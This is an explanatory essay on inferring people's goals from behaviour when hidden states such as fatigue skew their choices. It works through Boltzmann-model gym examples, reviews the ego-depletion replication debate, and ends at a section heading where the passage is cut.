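# Inferring goals from people whose behavior depends on hidden states such as fatigue

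## The inference problem and how a hidden state misleads the observer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a goal as a score, and a machine learns behavior that earns a high score. In IRL, the observer starts with the behavior and infers the score. Economists have long done something similar when they infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also notes this similarity.

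A person's *reward function* represents their goals by assigning a number to each outcome or action. Their *policy* is the rule, possibly a probabilistic one, for choosing an action in each situation. The observer tries to infer the reward function from the policy or, more often, from a limited record of actions drawn from it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which engineers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced maneuvers. They could have tried to copy the operator's policy directly, but Arora and Doshi point out that a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function usually still applies.

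The *planner* is the process that turns a person's goals into a policy, including their biases and limits. The term comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which proved that behavior alone cannot determine how to divide it into a planner and a reward function. So every IRL method assumes something about the planner. A wrong assumption may do little harm if the aim is only to imitate someone, because the inferred goals need only reproduce the behavior, but it gives wrong goals if the aim is to learn what the person actually wants.

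One standard assumption is the *Boltzmann model*, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, V(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta \, V(a'))}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter β measures *choice consistency*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high β they nearly always take the best action.

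When the model has two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, called the *log-odds*, equals β times the difference in value. An observer who knows β can therefore count choices, compute the log-odds and divide by β to get the difference in value. Without knowing β, the observer can learn only the product, which is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it. The two factors are not separately identifiable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that estimating β requires a reward function the observer already knows, and that the usual practice is to leave β at 1.

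### Three things that can be hidden

Observers rarely see everything that affects a choice. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) distinguish what the learner fails to see from what the demonstrator fails to see. The demonstrator's internal state, such as fatigue, may also affect the choice, and this problem needs a different solution.

An observer can infer the wrong goal when it misses a fact about the world that the person is responding to. Osa and colleagues describe a person who walks around an obstacle that a robot cannot detect, so the robot learns to make the same detour on open floor. In a medical example from *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026), doctors give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who are a quarter of the total, and Treatment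 B to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, conventional inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar driving example, in which the driver reacts when the car in front slows down, but the observer has no record of that car slowing.

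Skilled behavior can even look random. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert who knows which of two doors hides gold and which hides a tiger. The expert always opens the door with the gold, but because the gold is behind each door about half the time, an observer who doesn't know where it is sees random choices. A learner who imitates the expert by choosing at random gains 10 points half the time and loses 100 the other half, an average loss of 45 before any discount for delay.

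Inference can also fail because the person, rather than the observer, is wrong about the world. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) deals with users who act sensibly given their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. Standard IRL assumes these beliefs are accurate, so it learns the wrong rewards. In the paper's experiments, estimating the user's beliefs first and then inferring the rewards fixed the problem.

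Fatigue, cognitive load and weakened self-control are *hidden states*, conditions inside the person that affect behavior but are not seen by the observer. The inference can go wrong even when the person and the observer agree on every fact about the world. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the broader term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the learned model, and include irrationality among its sources.

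A single missed gym session fits all of these stories. Perhaps the gym was shut, perhaps the person wrongly believed it was shut, or perhaps they were worn out. It matters which one the observer picks. The method that Benac and colleagues propose assumes that the decision-makers are near-optimal, then looks for the smallest unrecorded influence on the reward that would make their actions come out right. That is a reasonable way to read clinicians. Applied to someone at the end of a double shift, it would turn every evening on the couch into a good decision with a missing fact behind it. (For some of those evenings this might even be correct, since rest can be what a tired person needs. But the method assumes the answer instead of finding it.)

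### The gym and the couch

In this example, a person chooses each evening between going to the gym and staying on the couch, and the gym is worth 2 units more to them. With β = 1, they go when rested with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. When tired, they go with probability 0.62, so the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.5. We assume for now that the person's goals are the same on both kinds of evening and that something else accounts for the drop. The size of the drop is invented, and how much real depletion changes people's choices is disputed.

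An observer who records only "gym" or "couch" watches two people with exactly these goals and responses to fatigue. One is tired on 10% of evenings and the other on 90%. The mostly rested person goes to the gym on 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.62 of evenings, or 85.5%, so the observer infers a value of 1.77, the log-odds of 85.5%. The mostly tired person goes on 64.8% of evenings, so the observer infers 0.61.

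| | Evenings at the gym | Inferred value of the gym | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tired | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2 |
| Tired 10% of the time | 85.5% | 1.77 | 2 |
| Tired 90% of the time | 64.8% | 0.61 | 2 |

The mostly rested person appears to value exercise about three times as much as the mostly tired one does. Suppose a scheduling assistant could free an evening for the gym by moving a phone call, which would inconvenience the person by 1 unit. Based on the inferred values, the assistant would move the call for the mostly rested person but not for the mostly tired one, although the trade is equally good for both.

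The same error can make an observer think a person's goals have changed. If the mostly tired person switches to an easier job and is now tired on 10% of evenings, their inferred value rises from 0.61 to 1.77 even though their goals are the same. The observer would have had no warning before the switch, because the pooled figure of 64.8% predicts attendance well as long as the person is tired on 90% of evenings.

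Part of this error comes from averaging. The mostly rested person's average log-odds are 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.85, but the observer infers 1.77. The curve that links value to probability flattens near the top, so a bad evening lowers attendance more than an equally good one raises it. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026), an econometrics paper, states that in models of this type, variation the analyst leaves out pulls the pooled coefficients toward zero, even when it is unrelated to the variables in the model. Suppose the gym is worth 3 to someone on half their evenings and 1 on the other half. The average is 2, but they go 84.2% of the time, so the observer infers 1.67. The observer would therefore underestimate how much this person values the gym on average, even if unusually energetic days exactly balanced the tired ones.

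### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more data here makes the observer more certain of the wrong number. After 100 evenings, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the mostly rested person, centered on the expected estimate, runs from 1.22 to 2.33, which contains the true value of 2. After 1,000 evenings, a little under three years, the interval has narrowed to between 1.60 and 1.95 and no longer contains the true value. For the mostly tired person, the interval after 100 evenings runs from 0.20 to 1.02, which already excludes the true value.

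*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows why algebraically, using the example of people who rate chatbot answers. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a choice in the normal state, $\delta$ the change that the hidden state makes to it, and $f$ the fraction of choices made in that state. The pooled probability is then $p_0 + f\delta$. For the mostly tired person, that is 0.88 − 0.9 × 0.26, or about 0.65. The formula does not depend on the number of observations, so more data reduce the random scatter around the pooled probability but not the shift $f\delta$.

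Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that state effects average out if they are independent and centered on a stable preference. That holds when the effects cancel in the choice probabilities, but not when they cancel only in the values, as the person who alternates between 3 and 1 shows. Siththaranjan and colleagues analyze hidden context in the limit of infinite data, where there is no sampling error, and the learned values still blend the contexts.

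A model that omits fatigue is *misspecified*, because its assumptions leave out part of the process that produced the data. Simulations suggest that misspecification can seriously impair inference. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) tested observers with the wrong model of whether a simulated person was still learning. After 181 recorded trajectories, the probability that the observer gave to the true reward function had barely risen above 4%. Where the person was learning and the observer assumed otherwise, inference did improve over time, because the person gradually settled into the behavior that the observer expected. Fatigue would not allow the same improvement, because it keeps recurring. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared observers who knew a simulated person's bias with observers who always assumed a Boltzmann chooser, and found that the wrong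 assumption impaired inference far more than differences between biases did.

The observer of the gym-goers needs a different kind of data, such as a nightly note of who was tired. With that note, both records would split into the same two figures, 88% and 62%, and the apparent difference in keenness would disappear, though the observer would still have to explain the 62%.

### Systems that learn what people want

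Engineers now build this inference into products. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen, offers help unprompted and adapts to the response. It treats engagement with an offer as a sign that the help was welcome and rejection as a sign that it was not. In a week-long study with ten participants, its score for choosing the right moments (macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.199 to 0.515, so this kind of learning works to a degree. But a user who rejects a suggestion out of exhaustion sends the same signal as one who never wanted it. That may not matter much for deciding when to interrupt, though it makes rejection a poorer guide to what the user wants to get done.

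In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to infer people's motives. They use Kleinberg and colleagues' term "inversion problem" for systems that model a person's behavior but miss the mental state behind it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives an everyday example in which a host sees a guest keep eating chips, concludes that the guest loves them and brings out more, while the guest wishes they could stop.

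Chatbot makers are the biggest users of these methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to score well on that model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the standard method uses a single fixed β for all comparisons, although people's reliability varies with context. It is unknown whether tired or distressed raters have shifted any chatbot's reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer the idea as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and their numbers are illustrative.

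*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a related task in which three people labeled texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Agreement between the labelers fell most steeply in the late batches, where long runs became more common. That looks like fatigue, but the evidence is thin because there were only three labelers and one showed only a weak trend.

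Designs that account for uncertainty about a person's goals can still leave out hidden states such as fatigue. In an assistance game, the framework behind *AssistanceZero* (2025), a machine helps a person whose reward function it cannot see and must infer from their actions. The person's policy depends on the situation and their goals, so the model includes fatigue only if the designer adds it.

To infer a tired person's goals, an observer first has to choose which hidden states to assume, which requires asking how well the evidence for willpower depletion holds up. The observer then decides whether each state changes the noise in the person's choices, the effort an action requires, or the preference itself. The next step is to work out what can be inferred from choices alone, and to collect data that separate the person's goals from their capacity to pursue them at a given moment, before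 fitting a model and checking it for wrong assumptions. Finally, the observer has to decide which state's choices represent what the person wants.

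## Which hidden states to assume: the evidence on willpower depletion

Many psychologists would once have blamed the missed gym sessions on used-up willpower. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that every act of self-control draws on the same limited supply of mental energy, so someone who has held their temper all day has less left for the gym in the evening. They called this effect *ego depletion*.

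A modeler who accepts this theory needs only one hidden number, the remaining supply of willpower. Self-control of any kind lowers it, rest restores it, and the lower it gets, the more likely the person is to stay on the couch. An observer with a diary of the person's day could estimate the number and account for it when inferring the person's goals. But if the theory is wrong, the observer would blame depletion for missed sessions that reflected what the person wanted.

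### The two-task experiment

The idea that willpower depletes came from older research on attention and habits. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister recalls reading about navy personnel who could not watch a sonar screen indefinitely, even when missing a submarine might have killed them. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. In both cases, self-control seemed to wear out with use.

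To test this, psychologists mostly give people two tasks in a row. Half the participants, chosen at random, start with a task that takes self-control, and the other half start with an easier version. The first task is often crossing out letters. In the easy version people cross out every "e" on a page, and in the hard version they have to skip any "e" that has another vowel nearby. Everyone then does the same second task, such as the Stroop task, where the word "blue" appears in red and the right answer is "red". If the group that began with the hard version does worse on the second task, researchers count the difference as ego depletion.

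They usually report it as an effect size, *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.62 means that about 73% of the depleted group do worse than the average person in the other group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

### Why the published average was too high

The figure of 0.62 comes from a 2010 meta-analysis of the published experiments. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) cite this meta-analysis as their own earlier work. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* (Arber, Ireland and colleagues, 2017) gives the estimate's 95% confidence interval as 0.57 to 0.67. The interval covers only the sampling error in the experiments that went into the average. If journals rejected experiments that found no effect, the average is too high however narrow the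 interval is.

The published average, near *d* = 0.6, could be much too high. With 30 people in each group, a result is statistically significant only if the observed *d* is at least about 0.52. If the true effect were zero and journals printed only significant results in the expected direction, the published effects would still average about 0.6. Luck and selection can't fully explain the published results, because only about one experiment in 40 would then be published, and hundreds of published successes would imply many thousands of discarded failures. Flexible data analysis, a small real effect, or both must have contributed. Still, the published average is weak evidence that the true effect is anywhere near 0.6.

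Evan Carter and Michael McCullough argued in 2014 that the depletion literature showed publication bias. The next year, they and their colleagues grouped the studies by type of second task and applied statistical corrections. The usual correction relies on the fact that small studies need large effects to reach significance. If small studies report bigger effects than large ones, the analyst extends that trend to a hypothetical study with no sampling error and uses the effect predicted there. According to Arber and colleagues' summary, the corrected effects were not distinguishable from zero.

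The answer depends on which experiments are included. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, reports that one of the same correction methods gave a medium-sized effect after studies with ineffective first tasks were removed. Removing those studies is reasonable to try if there is an independent way to tell which tasks are effective. But if tasks are judged by whether they produced depletion, removing the ineffective ones reintroduces the bias.

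Almost no published experiments have found that people did better after exerting themselves. Baumeister thinks this makes it absurd to attribute the depletion findings to chance, because luck would have produced just as many results in that direction. This would be a good argument if journals published results regardless of their direction. When researchers report every result, some do show people doing better after exertion. In the largest replication, 13 of 36 laboratories found that the depleted group did slightly better, though none of those 13 results was statistically significant on its own.

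### What happened when many labs ran the same experiment

Multi-lab replications avoid publication bias by design. The laboratories register their hypothesis and analysis in advance, follow the same protocol, and pool all their results.

In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people. Participants pressed a key when a word on the screen contained an "e", and those in the depletion group had to hold back if another vowel was close to it. Both groups then did a computer task that required them to ignore distracting information. The pooled effect was 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Hagger and Chatzisarantis note that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect.

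A second group chose tasks that had already produced a depletion effect. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) repeated an experiment that had found an effect of 0.48. At 12 laboratories, 1,775 people named the colors in which 256 words were shown. Three quarters of the words spelled a different color for the depletion group, while all of them matched for the control group. Both groups then did an antisaccade task, in which a sign flashes on one side of the screen and the participant has to look to the other side to see a letter that appears for a tenth of a second.

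The effect on errors, the main measure, was 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.19. The paper also reports an effect of 0.16 on reaction times, calculated after the team excluded 340 people whose answers were no better than guessing. The team had not preregistered this exclusion, and it left the effect on errors at 0.10. So 0.10 is the better estimate to use, about a fifth of the effect in the original experiment.

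The largest test came the same year. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,531 people at 36 laboratories and let each laboratory choose between two procedures. Twenty laboratories had people cross out letters on paper, then work on puzzles that asked them to trace a figure without lifting the pen. Most of the puzzles had no solution, and the laboratories measured how long people kept trying. The other 16 had participants write about a recent trip for five minutes, and the depletion group had to avoid any word containing "a" or "n". Participants in both groups then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

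The overall effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Vohs and colleagues also compared two hypotheses, one with no effect and one with an effect of around 0.30, roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 figures. The data were 4.4 times more likely under no effect. This is evidence against an effect of 0.30, but much weaker evidence against one of 0.05. Even a sample this large has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.11 or larger.

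Under its registered rules, the team excluded 30% of participants, far more than it had expected. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister complains that an editor made the team bury this successful analysis in a supplementary file. The full analysis is in the supplement, but the published abstract reports its result, and the analysis the team had committed to in advance was the one with exclusions. A modeler would do almost the same thing with an effect of 0.08 as with 0.06.

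### Were the tasks too weak, or the wrong ones?

Defenders of ego depletion have mostly argued that these experiments failed to deplete anyone. This is a reasonable objection to the 2016 replication. Dang reanalyzed its data and found that the depletion group reported hardly any more fatigue than the control group (*d* = 0.07). Baumeister says that the organizers rejected slower procedures because they wanted a quick one that could run on a computer, and he compares the procedure they chose to testing sleep loss by waking people ten minutes early.

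Hagger and Chatzisarantis reply that the task lasted about as long as those in many earlier experiments that had reported depletion, including the one that the 2016 protocol copied. This seems to me the most important point in the dispute, because it counts against the older literature whether or not ten minutes is long enough to deplete people. If it is, the 2016 replication was a fair test. If it isn't, the positive results of the earlier experiments with ten-minute tasks need some other explanation.

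Dang also found that within the 2016 depletion group, people who reported more effort on the letter task had slower and more variable reactions afterward. Baumeister takes this as a sign that the theory held wherever depletion occurred. But the experiment did not control how effortful people found the task, and people who struggle with a letter task may also be slower at the next computer task for reasons unrelated to depletion. Of the four ratings, only effort showed the pattern; fatigue, difficulty and frustration did not.

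The 2021 replications are harder to dismiss as failures to tire people out. In both of them the depletion group reported more tiredness, with effects of about 0.25, and rated the task as much harder. For the writing exercise in the study by Vohs and colleagues, the gap in rated effort and difficulty was enormous, at 3.09, yet performance on the estimation questions differed by only 0.01. A few minutes of intense effort, then, need not do anything measurable to what follows. (The participants weren't exhausted, though. Average fatigue in the depletion group was 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.)

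Vohs and colleagues found a larger depletion effect among people who said that the first task had fatigued them more. I would be careful about concluding from this that a modeler could tell when depletion is affecting someone's behavior by asking how tired they are. The analysis was exploratory, and participants rated their fatigue only after finishing the second task, so someone who had just given up on a puzzle might have decided that they must have been tired.

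Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, object to the tasks. They doubt that guessing the number of seeds in a watermelon takes self-control. Experience also affects performance, since someone who irons shirts will do better on a question about ironing. The scoring rewards answers that are close to those of a small comparison sample instead of close to the true answer. They also suspect that crossing out every "e" for 15 minutes is boring enough to deplete the control group.

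The puzzles have a different problem, which also came up in the previous section. People in the depletion group gave up 27 seconds sooner, out of about 17 minutes. Researchers treat this as a sign of weaker self-control, but Englert and Bertrams point out that stopping is the better choice when a puzzle has no solution. The experimenters removed participants who knew that the puzzles were unsolvable, which helps, but others may have suspected it. A researcher who interprets early quitting as a loss of capacity therefore has to assume that the participant's goal was to keep going.

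Vohs and colleagues can answer that they asked specialists in ego depletion to propose the tasks, and that earlier papers had used the same tasks to support the theory. If the estimation test does not measure self-control, those earlier papers don't support the theory either. They add that theories of depletion generally don't specify which tasks should work, which makes it easy to blame the task after any failure.

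### Longer tasks

The first task in all of these experiments was short, lasting about 5 to 15 minutes. Dang and colleagues suggested in 2021 that longer tasks would give larger effects, and the 2010 meta-analysis had also found that duration mattered.

Dang, Xiao and colleagues then tested this in *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025) with 2,078 people in 14 samples, some in laboratories and some online. The antisaccade task, which had been the second task in 2021, now came first and lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Participants then did a Go/No-go task, in which people respond quickly to most signals but hold back on others. The effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, and results were similar across samples. The data were more than 700 times more likely if an effect exists than if it doesn't.

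This is good evidence that sustained effort can impair later performance. It is weaker evidence that duration explains why the result differs from the earlier replications, because the 2025 experiment changed the tasks as well as their length. A direct test would randomly assign people to ten or forty minutes of the same work.

Other studies with demanding first tasks had mixed results. *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports four preregistered studies with 686 people. After a very effortful task, participants were less cautious on a Stroop task, meaning that they settled on an answer with less evidence. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) reports an experiment that found no evidence of depletion, but it limits this conclusion to certain task conditions.

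A much older kind of evidence, which gets less attention, comes from how people perform during the tiring task itself. Arber and colleagues had 111 people cross out letters by a two-part rule for ten minutes and tracked their accuracy page by page. It fell from 89% on the first page to 59% on the last page they counted. So performance on a dull, demanding task can get a lot worse within ten minutes, even though the effect on a *different* task afterward is close to zero. Someone modeling the gym-goer needs the effect on a different task, because the model has to capture whether a day at the office affects an evening choice about exercise.

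Accuracy also recovered on the final page of the booklet, and it did so again when Arber and colleagues removed the time limit and had 20 people work through all 13 pages. A supply that had run out should not come back just because the end is in sight. Baumeister had already revised the theory for a similar reason, after finding that depleted people could perform well when offered a good incentive. In the revised version, people conserve their remaining energy instead of using it all up, which leaves open whether a tired person is unable to exert self-control or just unwilling.

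### Did the 2025 result vindicate the theory?

Baumeister thinks it did. The new effect is larger than those in almost any other multi-lab replication in social psychology, and he argues that everyday life can drain people far more than an experiment can. With hundreds of published successes as well, he considers the case settled.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who worked on ego depletion for years and came to doubt it, accepts the new result in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. (He discloses that he wrote a methods paper with Dang.) He reads the experiment as showing ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. On his reading, the original theory was interesting because it claimed that a few minutes of resisting a cookie would drain a special resource, and the new experiment doesn't support that claim.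 Of the thousand or so existing studies, most of which used brief tasks, he writes that "the vast majority of those are still dead."

Baumeister and Inzlicht agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that long effort has consequences, and both cite field studies of health workers late in their shifts. Baumeister writes that "ego depletion is a kind of fatigue," which is most of what Inzlicht wanted defenders of the theory to concede. They still disagree about whether the old experiments count as evidence.

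I think Inzlicht is right here. An effect found after 40 minutes of work doesn't show that the effects reported after five minutes are real, and when laboratories ran the short versions and reported all their results, they found effects of 0.10 or less. Baumeister's complaint that the 2016 task was too short applies equally to older experiments of the same length. The 2025 experiment succeeded with computer tasks and partly online, which is evidence against another of Baumeister's explanations for the failures, that studies run by computer tend not to work and studies with live interaction do.

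The 2025 result supports Baumeister on one point, since it is no longer reasonable to say flatly that exerting self-control has no effect on later self-control. Inzlicht estimates that reliably detecting the new effect would take about 320 participants, which is a practical number. Dang and colleagues calculated in 2021 that detecting an effect of 0.10 would take 1,571 participants in each group.

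The 2025 experiment provides little evidence for either reading on whether all self-control shares a single supply. The antisaccade task and the Go/No-go task both require people to suppress a quick reaction to something on a screen, so fatigue confined to that skill would produce the same result. To support a shared supply, the long task would also have to affect something quite unlike it, such as sticking to a diet or going to the gym.

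### Does it depend on what people believe about willpower?

If only some people get depleted, an average effect near zero could hide a large effect in a minority. Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2010, when they reported that only people who believe willpower is limited show depletion. If they are right, a modeler could use a short questionnaire to identify the people whose choices need correcting.

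The original experiment had just 60 participants. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, suspect that its analysis treated about 1,440 answers as if each came from a different person, which would make the result look far more certain than it was. They repeated the experiment with 187 people and found neither depletion overall nor the predicted difference between believers and nonbelievers. One analysis of errors showed a significant link with beliefs, but in the opposite direction, and it was no longer significant when they removed one person who got 61.5% of the difficult items wrong.

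Carruth and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to rule out modest effects. Job also suggested that the replication may have failed because it used clear text. The depletion group in the original study worked from blurred text, and Job thinks such sloppy-looking material may have made people feel free to slack off afterward. This might be right, but the original article did not give that reason for the blurring, and an effect that depends on blurred text would be of little use for predicting whether someone will skip the gym.

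The wider evidence for the claim is also weak. Carruth and colleagues count 13 relevant studies, of which five found that beliefs had some influence and eight found none. Researchers had registered their plans and shared their data in seven of the eight negative studies, but in only one of the five positive ones. Two of the five found the reverse pattern, in which people who think willpower is unlimited showed more depletion. In the study by Vohs and colleagues, about 2,450 people answered the questions about willpower, and their answers did not predict who was affected. So a modeler shouldn't make the size of the fatigue effect depend on a person's beliefs about willpower.

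### From effect sizes to the gym

To use any of these numbers, the modeler has to turn a difference in test scores into a difference in choices. In the Boltzmann model with two options, the person behaves as if a random amount were added each evening to the difference in value, after which they take whichever option looks better. That random amount has a standard deviation of π/√3, or 1.81, divided by β. Lowering the difference in value by *d* standard deviations therefore lowers the log-odds by

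$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}} \times d \approx 1.81\, d$$

whatever β is. With *d* = 0.33, the middle of the 2025 range, tiredness lowers the gym-goer's log-odds by 0.60, from 2 to 1.40, and attendance from 88% to 80%.

The table does this for several effect sizes. Its last column covers the earlier example, in which the person is tired on 90% of evenings and the observer ignores fatigue. The true value of the gym is 2 throughout.

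| Source of the effect size | *d* | Fall in log-odds | Gym when tired | Value inferred if fatigue is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 87% | 1.90 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 86% | 1.84 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 80% | 1.45 |
| 2010 meta-analysis | 0.62 | 1.12 | 71% | 0.96 |
| Gym example | 0.83 | 1.50 | 62% | 0.61 |

The drop to 62% in the running example is larger than any of these studies supports, including the uncorrected meta-analysis. It is still useful for showing how the inference goes wrong, but not as an estimate of the typical effect of a hard day.

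Whether ignoring fatigue does any harm depends on the size of the effect. The scheduling assistant from the previous section moves the phone call only if it infers a value above 1. It infers 1.45 with the 2025 effect and correctly moves the call, but it infers 0.96 with the 2010 effect and wrongly doesn't move it.

Correcting for a large fatigue effect that doesn't exist can cause more error than ignoring a small one that does. Suppose the true effect is 0.06, but the modeler trusts the 2010 figure and builds in a fall of 1.12 on every tired evening. The mostly tired person goes to the gym 87% of the time. Fitting that attendance despite the assumed fall requires a gym value of about 2.95, which is off by 0.95. Ignoring fatigue would have given an error of only 0.10.

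This extrapolates a long way, from performance on laboratory tests to an everyday choice. Holding back a keypress is not much like deciding whether to exercise. Real fatigue can build up over ten hours instead of forty minutes, which might make the effect larger, while habit or a friend waiting at the gym might make it smaller. The laboratory standard deviation also includes lasting differences between people, whereas the randomness in the gym model is one person's variation from evening to evening. If a person varies less from night to night than people vary from each other, the same laboratory effect would mean a larger fall in that person's log-odds than the table shows.

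### What to assume

For brief exertion, such as a tense phone call or a resisted dessert, I would start from an effect close to zero. In a Bayesian model, which combines a starting guess (the *prior*) with the data, the prior for the fall in log-odds could be a bell curve centered on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Such events are hardly worth recording for this purpose, because the observer would need about 12,000 evenings of each kind, or more than 60 years in all, to reliably detect the difference between 88% and 87% attendance.

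The model should include long exertion. The 2025 study suggests centering the prior on a fall of 0.6, but the standard deviation should be much larger than the spread of the laboratory results because of the extrapolation. A standard deviation of 0.5 would put most of the probability between −0.4 and 1.6, which just includes the running example's 1.5. The observer could then learn something from the person's own record, although telling 88% from 80% takes about 340 evenings of each kind. The hidden state should represent hours of sustained, demanding work, not a count of temptations resisted.

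The assumption with the least evidence is that all self-control draws on a single fuel. Researchers once thought this fuel was glucose, but meta-analyses have cast doubt on that, according to *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards*.

A safer model gives each kind of effort its own effect on gym attendance, so that a day of concentration can have a different effect from a day of dealing with angry customers. The model can treat these effects as draws from a common distribution and estimate how widely they vary. If the effects turn out nearly equal, the model will behave much as if every kind of effort used up a single resource, but the modeler will have learned that from the person's behavior instead of assuming it.

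## What fatigue and cognitive load change: noise, effort cost or preference

When tiredness lowers the gym-goer's attendance from 88% to 62%, the observer still has to work out how. It helps to treat the gym's advantage of 2 units as 3.5 units of later benefit minus 1.5 units of effort tonight.

Perhaps tired people choose less reliably. Choice consistency then depends on the hidden state $s$, while the difference in value $\Delta V$ stays the same:

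$$\text{log-odds} = \beta(s)\,\Delta V$$

If β falls from 1 to 0.25, the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.5 and attendance drops to 62%, even though the person's desire to exercise hasn't changed.

Or perhaps exercise costs a tired person more. With $B$ for the benefit and $c(s)$ for the effort cost,

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta\,(B - c(s))$$

If the cost doubles from 1.5 to 3, the log-odds are again 0.5.

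Shallower planning can have the same effect. Someone who looks ahead only far enough to notice 2 of the 3.5 units of benefit sees an advantage of 2 − 1.5, or 0.5. A change in tastes can also have this effect if the person notices the whole benefit but cares less about the future, so that 3.5 units later feel like 2 units now. All four explanations predict 62%.

These explanations lead to different advice, though. Suppose the scheduling assistant can free a tired evening by moving a phone call, which loses 1 unit of value. If tiredness only adds noise, going to the gym is still worth 2 units, and a 62% chance of going is worth 1.24, so the assistant should move the call. If tiredness raises the effort cost, going is worth only 0.5 on that evening, so the assistant should leave the call where it is.

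### How noise can look like a change in preference

Olschewski and Rieskamp give a simple example in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*. People choose the riskier of two gambles 40% of the time without time pressure and 45% of the time with it. The increase could come from a greater willingness to take risks or from more random mistakes, which push choice rates toward 50%. In log-odds, 40% is −0.41 and 45% is −0.20, so halving choice consistency would explain the whole difference without any change in risk preference.

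To tell noise from a change in preference, an experimenter needs some options that people usually accept and others that they usually decline. Noise makes people accept the first kind less often and the second kind more often. Someone who prefers the couch to the gym by 2 units goes to the gym on 12% of evenings when rested. If tiredness cuts β to 0.25, they go on 38% of evenings. If it adds 1.5 units of effort cost instead, they go on 3%.

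Olschewski and Rieskamp estimated taste and noise together. In their main model, the utility $U$ of a gamble is its average payoff plus $r$ times the standard deviation of its payoffs, where a negative $r$ means that the person dislikes risk. The probability of choosing gamble $y$ over gamble $x$ is

$$P(y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{U(y) - U(x)}{\theta}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve and a larger $\theta$ means noisier choices. In one of their two experiments, 43 current and former students chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with 2 seconds.

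Across the two experiments, people took more risks under time pressure. In the fitted model, this increase was explained by less consistent choices, with no systematic change in the risk-preference parameter $r$. Slightly more people also switched to simple rules, such as comparing only the worst outcomes. An analyst who looked only at the percentage of risky choices would have concluded that time pressure makes people like risk more.

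### Cognitive load

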